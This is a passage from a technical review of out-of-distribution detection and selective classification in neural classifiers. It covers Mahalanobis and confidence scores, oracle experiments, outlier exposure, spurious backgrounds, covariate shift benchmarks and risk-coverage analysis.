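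A better model of the ID data can therefore be a worse detector. In Li and colleagues' example, the normal distribution that fits the ID data best has mean 0. The one that detects best has a mean far below zero, because its density then falls steadily from left to right, as the ratio does. They found the same conflict in a network trained on ImageNet. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to the network's features, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions alike. Detection improved at every step. In generative models of celebrity faces, a higher density on ID images did not consistently go with better detection of CIFAR-10 images.

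Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose ID brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores the square of the brightness instead, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.01, where the density is 5, and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.81, where it is about 0.56. The two inputs had equal density before, and now their densities differ by a factor of nine. The ratio of OOD to ID density at each input doesn't change, because the new scale multiplies both densities there by the same factor.

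In many dimensions, the point of highest density may be one that never occurs. For 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, the density is highest when all the values are zero, but draws lie about 55 units from that point because there is so much more space further out. A detector that checks whether an input is typical, meaning that its density is close to the usual density of ID inputs, would flag the all-zero input. Li and colleagues object that typicality has several definitions, that these can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

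The argument is strongest where ID and OOD inputs overlap. Where they do not, the OOD density is zero throughout the ID region, so knowing that region is enough to detect OOD inputs perfectly. This is why Garov and Chaudhuri can prove that a density-based learner works under their assumptions, although Li and colleagues' objection is sound in general. For a real classifier, detection therefore depends on whether ID and OOD inputs stay separate in the representation that the detector uses. Photographs of cats and foxes are different images, but their features can coincide if training discards what distinguishes them. Later sections discuss this problem under the loss of domain features and the label blindness theorem.

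## Experiments with classes the classifier was never taught

A network trained only to separate cats from vehicles doesn't need to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but the features it extracted from photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

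A second network, the much smaller and older LeNet-5, was trained only on images of automobiles and trucks. Its confidence on dogs had nearly the same distribution as its confidence on trucks, even though many of the pictures plainly show a dog. No confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

Both are small constructed cases, with two or three known classes, one new class and tiny pictures. They show that a network can discard the difference between a known class and a new one, but not how often this happens. ImageNet is a fairer test because its 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog, and a network needs finer features to tell many similar classes apart.

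### How much the features retain

Li and colleagues studied four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches). The new classes came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes), Textures (close-ups of patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species). For each network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate ID features from OOD features using examples of both, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no OOD examples to train on, so the oracle's AUROC approximates the best that any feature-based score could achieve.

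They could then split the error of the Mahalanobis score into three parts. If $A$ stands for an AUROC,

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{select}})}_{\text{other causes}}$$

Here $A_{\text{select}}$ is the AUROC of the same Mahalanobis score computed from only the most helpful feature directions. To find them, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. With invented values of 0.70 for the plain score, 0.82 after selection and 0.90 for the oracle, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features,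 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from other causes, such as features that do not form Gaussian clouds.

Irrelevant features weaken detection because the Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose 512 features vary independently in the ID data, and a new class differs in only one of them, by four standard deviations. The squared distance along that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC falls to 0.88 over 32 features, including the useful one, and to 0.64 over all 512, because random variation in the other 511 obscures the one informative deviation.

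In the real networks, selecting the directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But selecting them requires OOD data, and the most useful directions differ between datasets. With one of the ViTs, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two refinements, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, try to discount unhelpful directions using only ID data, but they improved detection with the ViTs little or not at all.

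Li and colleagues call the first part of the error irreducible, but a linear oracle cannot establish this, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. A more serious problem is that an oracle can learn to recognise a particular dataset instead of learning what makes a class new. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. They fitted a linear detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, much as for the oracle. They then fitted it on several other OOD datasets and tested it on the same test images. The table gives average AUROCs, in per cent, for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six designs trained on CIFAR-100.

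| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted on the same OOD dataset | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Linear, fitted on other OOD datasets | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| Score that uses no OOD data | 89.1 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet, a score without any OOD data is almost 10 points behind the detector fitted on the same dataset, but only 2.5 points behind the one fitted on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, fitting on other OOD datasets is worse than using none. (A small neural network in place of the linear detector reached 99.1% on ImageNet in the first test, so the restriction to flat boundaries cost little there.)

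Given these results, the three-part split may understate the unavoidable error and overstate, by the same amount, the error that a better detector could remove. If an oracle separates ID from OOD images partly by their style, it overstates how well the features capture new classes. The results are also consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the useful directions depend on the OOD data.

### High confidence on unfamiliar objects

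When the features of ID and OOD images overlap, scores computed from the logits can overlap too, because the network computes the logits from those features. These scores can also fail when the features differ. The ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested were about as confident on the striped patterns in the Textures class "Striped" as on ID photographs, and MSP, the largest logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) all did about as well as guessing.

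ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes cause the opposite error, because their low MSP makes them look OOD. Using hand-checked labels, Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, and the logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6.

"Striped" and the multi-object photographs are extreme subsets that illustrate the two errors but do not show how common they are. A broader test covered 14 networks and all three OOD collections. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the other three scores were also above 60%. The table gives MSP's FPR@95, in per cent, for four of the networks. ConvNeXt V2-L is a modern convolutional network, and DINOv2 ViT-G/14 is a very large ViT first trained on unlabelled internet images.

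| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

This is the paper's best evidence that confident errors on new classes are common, because it does not depend on a hand-picked class. However, some of the accepted OOD images have only moderate confidence, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept many that the network classifies without much confidence. A stricter threshold would accept fewer OOD images but send more ID images to a person.

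Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on MultiNLI. The logit-based scores had an FPR@95 of 95% to 96% on pairs from the SNLI dataset and 83% to 88% on pairs from the QNLI dataset.

The SNLI figure means the scores did not separate the two datasets at all. But this is weak evidence of confident errors, because SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions. Every pair has a right answer, and BART may well have given it. QNLI is a better test because its pairs come from a question-answering dataset, so the task is different.

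### New objects on familiar backgrounds

A classifier may also give a new object a confident label because of its surroundings. Most photographs of ducks show water, so a network trained to recognise waterbirds can get many of them right by recognising water. The background is then a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and controlled how often each kind appeared on its usual background. They used water and land scenes from a collection of photographs of places as OOD inputs, along with house numbers and two collections of other scenes. The networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird".

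When backgrounds matched the birds only half of the time, and so didn't help predict the class, energy had an FPR@95 of 60% on the water and land scenes and 19% on the other images. When they matched 90% of the time, these figures rose to 74% and 51%. The rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain, because results on the water and land scenes varied by about 12 points between training runs. The detector accepted most of these scenes even without the correlation, so a shared background seems to cause errors by itself. The effect of the correlation was clearer for the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. As colour and digit became more strongly correlated in training, FPR@95 on other digits with the same colours rose from 5% to 30%.

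A third experiment trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. In the training data, 83% of the grey-haired people were men. The networks labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. The next table compares detectors on the celebrities and on the birds, with 70% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. All figures are FPR@95 in per cent. The Gram score checks whether features occur together as they do in the training data.

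| Score | Birds: water and land scenes | Birds: other images | Hair: bald men | Hair: other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 |
| Gram | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 3.1 |

The two feature-based scores detected nearly all the images that shared neither object nor setting with the training data. They did far worse on images of a new object in a familiar setting.

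Ming and colleagues also proved that inputs of this kind can receive any level of confidence. In their model, an image has some features that define its class and others that describe its setting, all with Gaussian distributions. If the training data come from too few settings, some combination $s$ of the setting features predicts the class equally well in all of them. A classifier can then rely on $s$ even if its training rewards only cues that work in every setting. For a new object whose own features favour neither of two equally common classes, the probability of the first class is

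$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how well $s$ predicts the class. With $\beta = 1$, a value of $s = 2.3$ gives a confidence of 99%. The theorem only states that such an input exists, but in this model it need not be exotic. If $s$ has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, its average among waterbirds is also 1, and about a tenth of ordinary waterbird photographs exceed 2.3. An empty lake with the background of one of those photographs would get the label "waterbird" with 99% confidence.

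### Attempts to repair the classifier

**Outlier exposure.** The training loss for this method has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the right class. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is smallest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability for an outlier $x'$. In the three-class pet classifier, an outlier with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 3.08 before weighting, and one with equal probabilities contributes 1.10.

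In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and small photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on every new class of input except handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike the outliers. They measured the accuracy loss of more than 10% under covariate shift using two other photograph collections with the same classes, and CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell. The results are averages over three training runs, but they cover only one small network and one choice of outliers.

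A network trained with outlier exposure can still choose only among the known classes, so Li and colleagues also tested adding an "unseen" class for everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on two known CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network classified bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but often mistook hamsters and mice for a known class.

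The extra class learns to separate the known classes from its own training examples. If ID images and outliers are equally common in training, its ideal output is

$$p(\text{unseen} \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{outlier}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + p_{\text{outlier}}(x)}$$

Training does little to control this ratio for a hamster, which is rare in both groups and looks more like a porcupine than a skyscraper. This experiment is also a small constructed case, and having only two outlier classes makes it severe. Rashid and colleagues' "none" class, trained on far more varied examples, had an FPR@95 of only about 6% on realistic test sets. A broad collection of outliers can evidently cover much of what a benchmark contains, but nobody knows whether it also covers what a particular user will send.

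**Bayesian uncertainty.** A Bayesian classifier considers many possible settings of the network's weights, each with a probability given the training data. Where these versions disagree about an input, the data have not settled the answer. The total uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of the average prediction, and it has two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta)$$

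The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual versions $\theta$. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much they disagree. Suppose one version gives a fox a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and another gives the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, but their average is 50% for each animal, with an entropy of 0.693, so the epistemic part is 0.368. If training on more photographs of cats and dogs leads both versions to give the fox a 90% chance of being a cat, the epistemic part drops to zero, even though the training data still contains no foxes.

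Li and colleagues tested whether more training data makes a Bayesian classifier worse at detecting OOD inputs. They took the features of an ImageNet network and trained a Bayesian final layer to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added in-distribution (ID) data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. This is a real objection to the method as people often use it, but the experiment made only the last layer uncertain. If the whole network is uncertain, even unlimited ID data may not determine how it classifies inputs unlike any in that data, so plausible versions of the network could still disagree about a fox, a class they were never taught. The experiment, with three classes and one Bayesian layer, therefore does not show that more data always removes the disagreement used to detect OOD inputs.

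**Other scores and models.** Li and colleagues also put the Mahalanobis score and MSP on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores cannot help where the features of ID and OOD images coincide, because both scores rely on the same faulty information. They also tried a diffusion transformer, a generative model of ImageNet pictures, and scored each image by how well the model could remove noise added to it. The model had never trained on Textures but often restored those images accurately, so it failed badly at detecting them. It did moderately well on iNaturalist.

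### Larger models

Training on more varied data may lead networks to learn more features, some of which may distinguish new classes from known ones. Scale does help, as the FPR@95 of MSP on ImageNet-OOD was 83% for ResNet-18 and 56% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14. But Li and colleagues found that scale reduced the error from indistinguishable features very slowly, and the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for the largest network. The best of six ordinary detectors performed worse than the oracle throughout, and selecting the right directions closed much of the gap.

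They also plotted MSP's AUROC against ImageNet accuracy for 54 networks. AUROC at first rose roughly linearly with accuracy, but on ImageNet-OOD it varied widely among networks with an accuracy of about 75% or more, depending on their earlier training data. Some of the best had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images. Their AUROC was much higher than that of equally accurate networks because they had already been trained on the supposedly new classes.

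Accuracy is a less reliable guide to OOD detection when researchers hold the network design and the data fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that differed in how they were trained, for example in how the training images were altered. Higher ID accuracy did not generally go with better OOD detection. This is compatible with the first study, where accuracy rose partly because networks were larger or had trained on more data, which can also help detection. Changing the training recipe can raise accuracy without adding features that distinguish new classes.

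Newer networks still fail to detect many images from unknown classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's validation set for mislabeled pictures that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". Annotators checked each picture against the most similar known classes and kept 655. The researchers combined eight networks trained on ImageNet labels with 21 detectors. The best pairing used the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B and had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. ResNet-50's best result was 80.2%.

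These pictures are harder than images of new classes usually are, because ImageNet's own checkers mistook them for a known class. Their advantage over most OOD datasets is that they were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector cannot pick them out by photographic style.

### The case for detectors

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues. He found the same kind of gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors, but its size varied widely. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD inputs, the oracle's AUROC was 0.001 higher than the best detector's, and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.999. In most of the near-OOD tests, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10. It was largest, at 0.29, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the best detector reached 0.60.

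These gaps are approximate because the oracle used measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, while two of the three detectors used the ordinary features. In one test a detector beat the oracle. Still, for some new classes, such as the house numbers, an ID-only detector has almost nothing left to gain.

Balachandran's tests on scanned documents are closer to practice than tests that mix dogs with trucks. He removed one type of document, such as memos or forms, from the training data, retrained the network and treated that type as OOD. The best detector reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the four types he tried. One detector at first had an AUROC of 0.33 on memos because the network had been trained on them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After the correction, the same detector reached 0.91.

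He also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows steadily as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. He had measured closeness with a detection score, which made the correlation of −0.79 partly circular. With an independent measure, the correlation was only −0.035, so a new class's similarity to the training data is a poor guide to how much a detector will miss.

The best defence of post-hoc scores is that an input's distance from the training features can be a useful sign that the input is OOD, even though it is not the probability of that. In Ming and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance caught more than 99% of the images that had neither birds nor a familiar background, while MSP missed almost half of them. A user who mainly expects classes this far from the training data has good reason to run a feature-based detector. The choice still needs checking on several kinds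 of image, because in Sun and colleagues' test Mahalanobis distance accepted 84% of photographs of places as in-distribution.

This defence does not work for classes whose features coincide with those of a known class. Li and colleagues recommend training the network on many classes beforehand to give it more features to work with. They recommend adding an "anything else" class only where users can collect representative examples of the inputs the classifier will receive. They doubt that collecting such examples is possible for self-driving cars, which keep encountering different unfamiliar objects.

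## Experiments with known classes that look different

The pet classifier can label a cat correctly in a photo taken at dusk, whereas any label it gives a fox is wrong because fox isn't one of its classes. An experiment on covariate shift therefore has to count both the errors a detector catches and the correct predictions it rejects.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers (the risk) against the share of answers the system accepts (the coverage). Suppose the pet classifier labels five photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and gets the third and fifth wrong.

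| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The last column shows the ideal curve, which the classifier would reach if its two errors had the two lowest confidences. If a share $a$ of all answers is right, the ideal risk at coverage $c$ is

$$r^*(c) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

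The area under the curve summarises it in one number. In this example, the average risk over the five rows is 0.197 and the ideal average is 0.130, so the excess is 0.067. Subtracting the ideal matters because a less accurate classifier has a higher average risk however well it ranks its answers. A classifier that got three of the five photographs wrong but gave those three the lowest confidences would have an average risk of 0.287 and an excess of zero.

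### Calibration and ranking

A threshold can fail under covariate shift even if the ranking stays perfect. Suppose a classifier with a confidence of 0.9 is right 90% of the time on clear photographs but only 60% of the time in fog. A user who chose the threshold on clear photographs would expect one error in ten at that confidence, but would get four in ten in fog.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), the standard early study of this problem, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues damaged test images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. As the damage grew more severe, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on clean data, calibrated networks well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best on damaged images.

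Better calibration would correct the threshold in the fog example, but it cannot improve the ranking of answers. If a recalibration turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.70, the wrong answer in the table still ranks above the right one, and the risk at every coverage is unchanged. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes this point about what he calls the selective classification gap, the distance between a classifier's curve and the ideal one. He divides the gap into five sources of error, including unavoidable label noise, the network's limits and ranking mistakes.

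Confidence scores are worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar-looking images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severities, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier network misclassified. The AUROC of MSP for this ranking was 0.878 on clean photographs, 0.827 on ImageNet-R and 0.684 on ImageNet-A. The excess area was about 0.05 to 0.06 for the main groups of corruptions in ImageNet-C, 0.115 for ImageNet-R and 0.236 for ImageNet-A. An order-preserving recalibration would not change these figures.

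### Which changes leave errors above the threshold

Averly and Chao set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted how many shifted images it also accepted. Their classifiers included a standard ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14, which learned from a large, varied collection of captioned pictures and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.

They report accuracy and acceptance separately, but subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate gives a lower limit on accepted errors, because a system cannot accept more correct answers than the classifier gives. The table shows this limit as a share of all images in each collection, and all its figures are percentages. ImageNet-V2 consists of newer photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet photographs.

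| Images | ResNet-50: right | Accepted | Accepted errors, at least | CLIP: right | Accepted | Accepted errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 21.5 | 75.8 | 94.6 | 18.8 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 41.6 | 59.6 | 87.4 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 71.6 | 35.4 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 20.5 |

Shift explains little of the 21.5% for ImageNet-V2. A network with 74% accuracy on ordinary photographs would let through errors on at least 21% of them at this threshold, because accepting 95% of all answers means accepting most of the errors too. On the sketches, by contrast, the threshold rejects a third of ResNet-50's answers for low confidence, but at least 63% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

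The makers of ImageNet-A kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so this ResNet-50's accuracy of zero in that row follows from the selection. CLIP classifies 71% of the same images correctly. Averly and Chao add that the ResNet-50 misclassifications were confident, which would also explain why the threshold accepts more of these photographs than of the sketches. The row shows that natural photographs of known classes can cause many confident errors, but not how often a camera would take such photographs.

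Results with artificially damaged images are more reassuring. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) applied four corruptions to ImageNet photographs at the highest severity. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74% to 56% with changed brightness, about 15% with snow or blur, and 6% with random noise. They also made adversarial changes to photographs, altering pixel values by tiny amounts, at most 0.05, calculated to make a network err.

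The next table gives the AUROC for separating the resulting errors from correct predictions on unaltered photographs. "Mahalanobis" uses the last layer. PGD and AutoAttack are standard adversarial attacks.

| Source of the errors | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary errors) | 0.863 | 0.760 | 0.555 |
| Brightness | 0.928 | 0.909 | 0.591 |
| Snow | 0.947 | 0.977 | 0.792 |
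| Blur | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.687 |
| Noise | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| AutoAttack on the same network | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.810 |
| PGD on the same network | 0.381 | 0.218 | 0.885 |
| PGD on a different network | 0.719 | 0.637 | 0.463 |

MSP separates errors on damaged photographs from correct answers better than it separates errors on undamaged ones. Heavy damage lowers confidence along with accuracy, so many of the resulting errors fall below a sensible confidence threshold. Brightness causes the fewest errors of the four corruptions, but those errors are harder to catch.

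With PGD, by contrast, the AUROC was 0.381, which means the network was usually more confident in a wrong answer on an attacked photograph than in a right answer on an unaltered one. PGD changes the image in small steps, 40 in this experiment, each of which makes the right answer less likely. The steps can continue after the predicted label has changed, which probably explains the high confidence.

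Mahalanobis distance detects these attacked images fairly well, but it does worse than guessing when the attacker calculates the changes on another network. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who took the detector into account usually evaded it.

### Five kinds of shift compared

The five kinds of shift in the study are corruptions, attacks, new classes, computer-generated images of known classes, and photographs that show objects from two or more known classes. The last kind differs from both the fox and the cat at dusk. If a cat sits beside a dog, both objects belong to known classes, but neither label alone is correct for the whole picture.

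The task in these experiments was to tell shifted images from ordinary ones, whether or not the classifier labelled them correctly. Each cell gives the AUROC for a ViT first and a ResNet-50 second.

| Kind of shift | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Attacks | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
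| Generated images | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.61 |
| Corruptions | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.89 |
| Several classes in one image | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.39 | 0.26 / 0.30 |

No score does well in every row. With the ViT, Mahalanobis distance over all layers is the best of the four on corruptions, attacks and generated images, but it rates photographs with several objects as more familiar than ordinary ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues took those photographs from another collection, so they checked whether its style was responsible by testing similar photographs from it that contain only one of the known classes. Most detectors performed close to chance on these, so the extra objects explain most of the difference.

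Results also vary within one kind of shift. Mahalanobis distance computed from the first block of layers in the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.98 on noisy images and 0.46 on blurred ones, a failure that averaging over corruptions hides. Early layers respond to the fine detail that noise adds. Blur removes detail, which may leave the outputs of these layers closer to the average.

Unfamiliar images are not always harder to classify. The ResNet-50 labelled pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, with 89% accuracy, compared with 74% for real photographs. It was also more confident on the BigGAN pictures, so MSP had an AUROC of 0.41. BigGAN may produce unusually typical examples of each class. On pictures from Stable Diffusion, a newer generator, accuracy was 47% and MSP had an AUROC of 0.70.

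Guille-Escuret and colleagues then combined several scores. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the scores of correctly classified ordinary photographs, so an unusual combination counts as a warning even if each score is normal. This raised the average AUROC over the five kinds from 0.776 for the best single detector to 0.844 on the ViT, and from 0.719 to 0.739 on the ResNet-50. The full version takes more than ten times as long as classifying the image, but a version with five scores that are quick to compute added only 25% to the ViT's classification time and averaged 0.827.

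They also found that detectors good at recognising corrupted or attacked images tended to be good at recognising classification errors on those images, and concluded that users may not have to choose between detecting shifts and detecting errors. Their measure cannot support this conclusion because it compares errors on shifted images with correct answers on ordinary images. It leaves out correct answers on shifted images, which a shift detector would wrongly reject.

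Suppose a detector gives every foggy photograph a score of 0.2 and every clear one a score of 0.8. Its AUROC on the study's measure is 1.0, because every error in fog scores lower than every correct answer in clear weather. Its AUROC among the foggy photographs alone is 0.5, because they all have the same score. During a week of fog, a user would therefore have to review every photograph or none.

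### Adding features to confidence

Shin and Kim tested the harder task, which is to rank a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones within a single shifted collection. They start from a geometric argument about what MSP misses. For ViT-B/16, the feature vector $\phi$ contains 768 numbers. Let $w_j$ be the weights that produce the logit of class $j$. If $k$ is the top class, the gradient of MSP with respect to the features is

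$$\nabla_\phi\, p_k = p_k \Big( w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j \Big)$$

A small change in the features raises or lowers MSP along only one direction in feature space. To a first approximation, small changes at right angles to that direction have no effect. ViT-B/16 has 768 feature dimensions, so this leaves 767 dimensions in which the features can vary slightly with almost no change in MSP.

A simple classifier might have two features, $u$ and $v$, and use the logits $u$ for "cat" and $-u$ for "dog". It would label a photograph with $u = 2$ and $v = 0$ "cat" with a confidence of 0.98, and would do the same for one with $u = 2$ and $v = 9$. If $v$ was always close to 0 in the cats that the network learned to classify correctly, a value of 9 is a reason for doubt, but MSP cannot use it because the logits don't depend on $v$.

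The argument is weaker than it sounds. In the example, MSP does not depend on $v$ at all, but in a network with many classes the gradient points in different directions for different inputs, so this insensitivity is only local. Any smooth score that reduces the features to one number has the same property, including the one Shin and Kim propose. They accept that the geometry shows only where additional information could be found, and that experiments are needed to determine which of that information predicts errors.

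Their method, Canary, needs no further training of the classifier and works in four steps.

1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images, finds the 512 directions along which they vary most, and removes those directions. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions. The removed directions should contain most of what separates the classes, which MSP already reflects.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class. A picture labelled "cat" is therefore compared only with cats.
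3. It converts the distance and the MSP into percentiles, using correctly classified images from a validation set. A distance percentile $s_r$ of 0.02 means that only 2% of those images lay further from their neighbours. For the confidence, $s_m$ is the corresponding percentile of MSP.
4. It combines the two percentiles with a weight $w$, chosen on clean images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

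Suppose one image has $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.02$, and another has $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.5$. With $w = 0.8$ their scores are −1.19 and −0.87, so the second image ranks higher despite its lower MSP. With $w = 0.95$ the scores are −0.68 and −0.91, so the first image ranks higher. The best weight was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network on which MSP worked less well.

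Comparing an image only with its predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when Shin and Kim used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP. Most of the information this comparison adds is about how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects. The class-by-class comparison was still safer on ImageNet-A, where comparing ViT-B/16's features with all the training images at once made the combined score worse than MSP alone.

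The experiment tested five networks on 75 versions of ImageNet-C, one for each combination of corruption and severity, and on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, for a total of 385 test cells. Canary matched or improved on MSP in 382 cells by excess area and in 379 by AUROC. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of MSP.

This is an impressive record of doing no harm, but the gains are small. The table gives AUROCs for three of the networks.

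| Network | Mahalanobis, all 77 cells | MSP, all 77 cells | Canary, all 77 cells | MSP, ImageNet-A | Canary, ImageNet-A | MSP, ImageNet-R | Canary, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.4231 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.6842 | 0.6865 | 0.8272 | 0.8289 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8070 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.6982 | 0.7117 | 0.8373 | 0.8519 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.7756 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.6240 | 0.6396 | 0.8133 | 0.8413 |

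The improvement from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 means that Canary correctly orders eight more of every 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The study also measures the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage. This share fell from 9.82% to 9.80% on ViT-B/16, a change a user would hardly notice, and from 15.53% to 15.33% on EfficientNet-B4.

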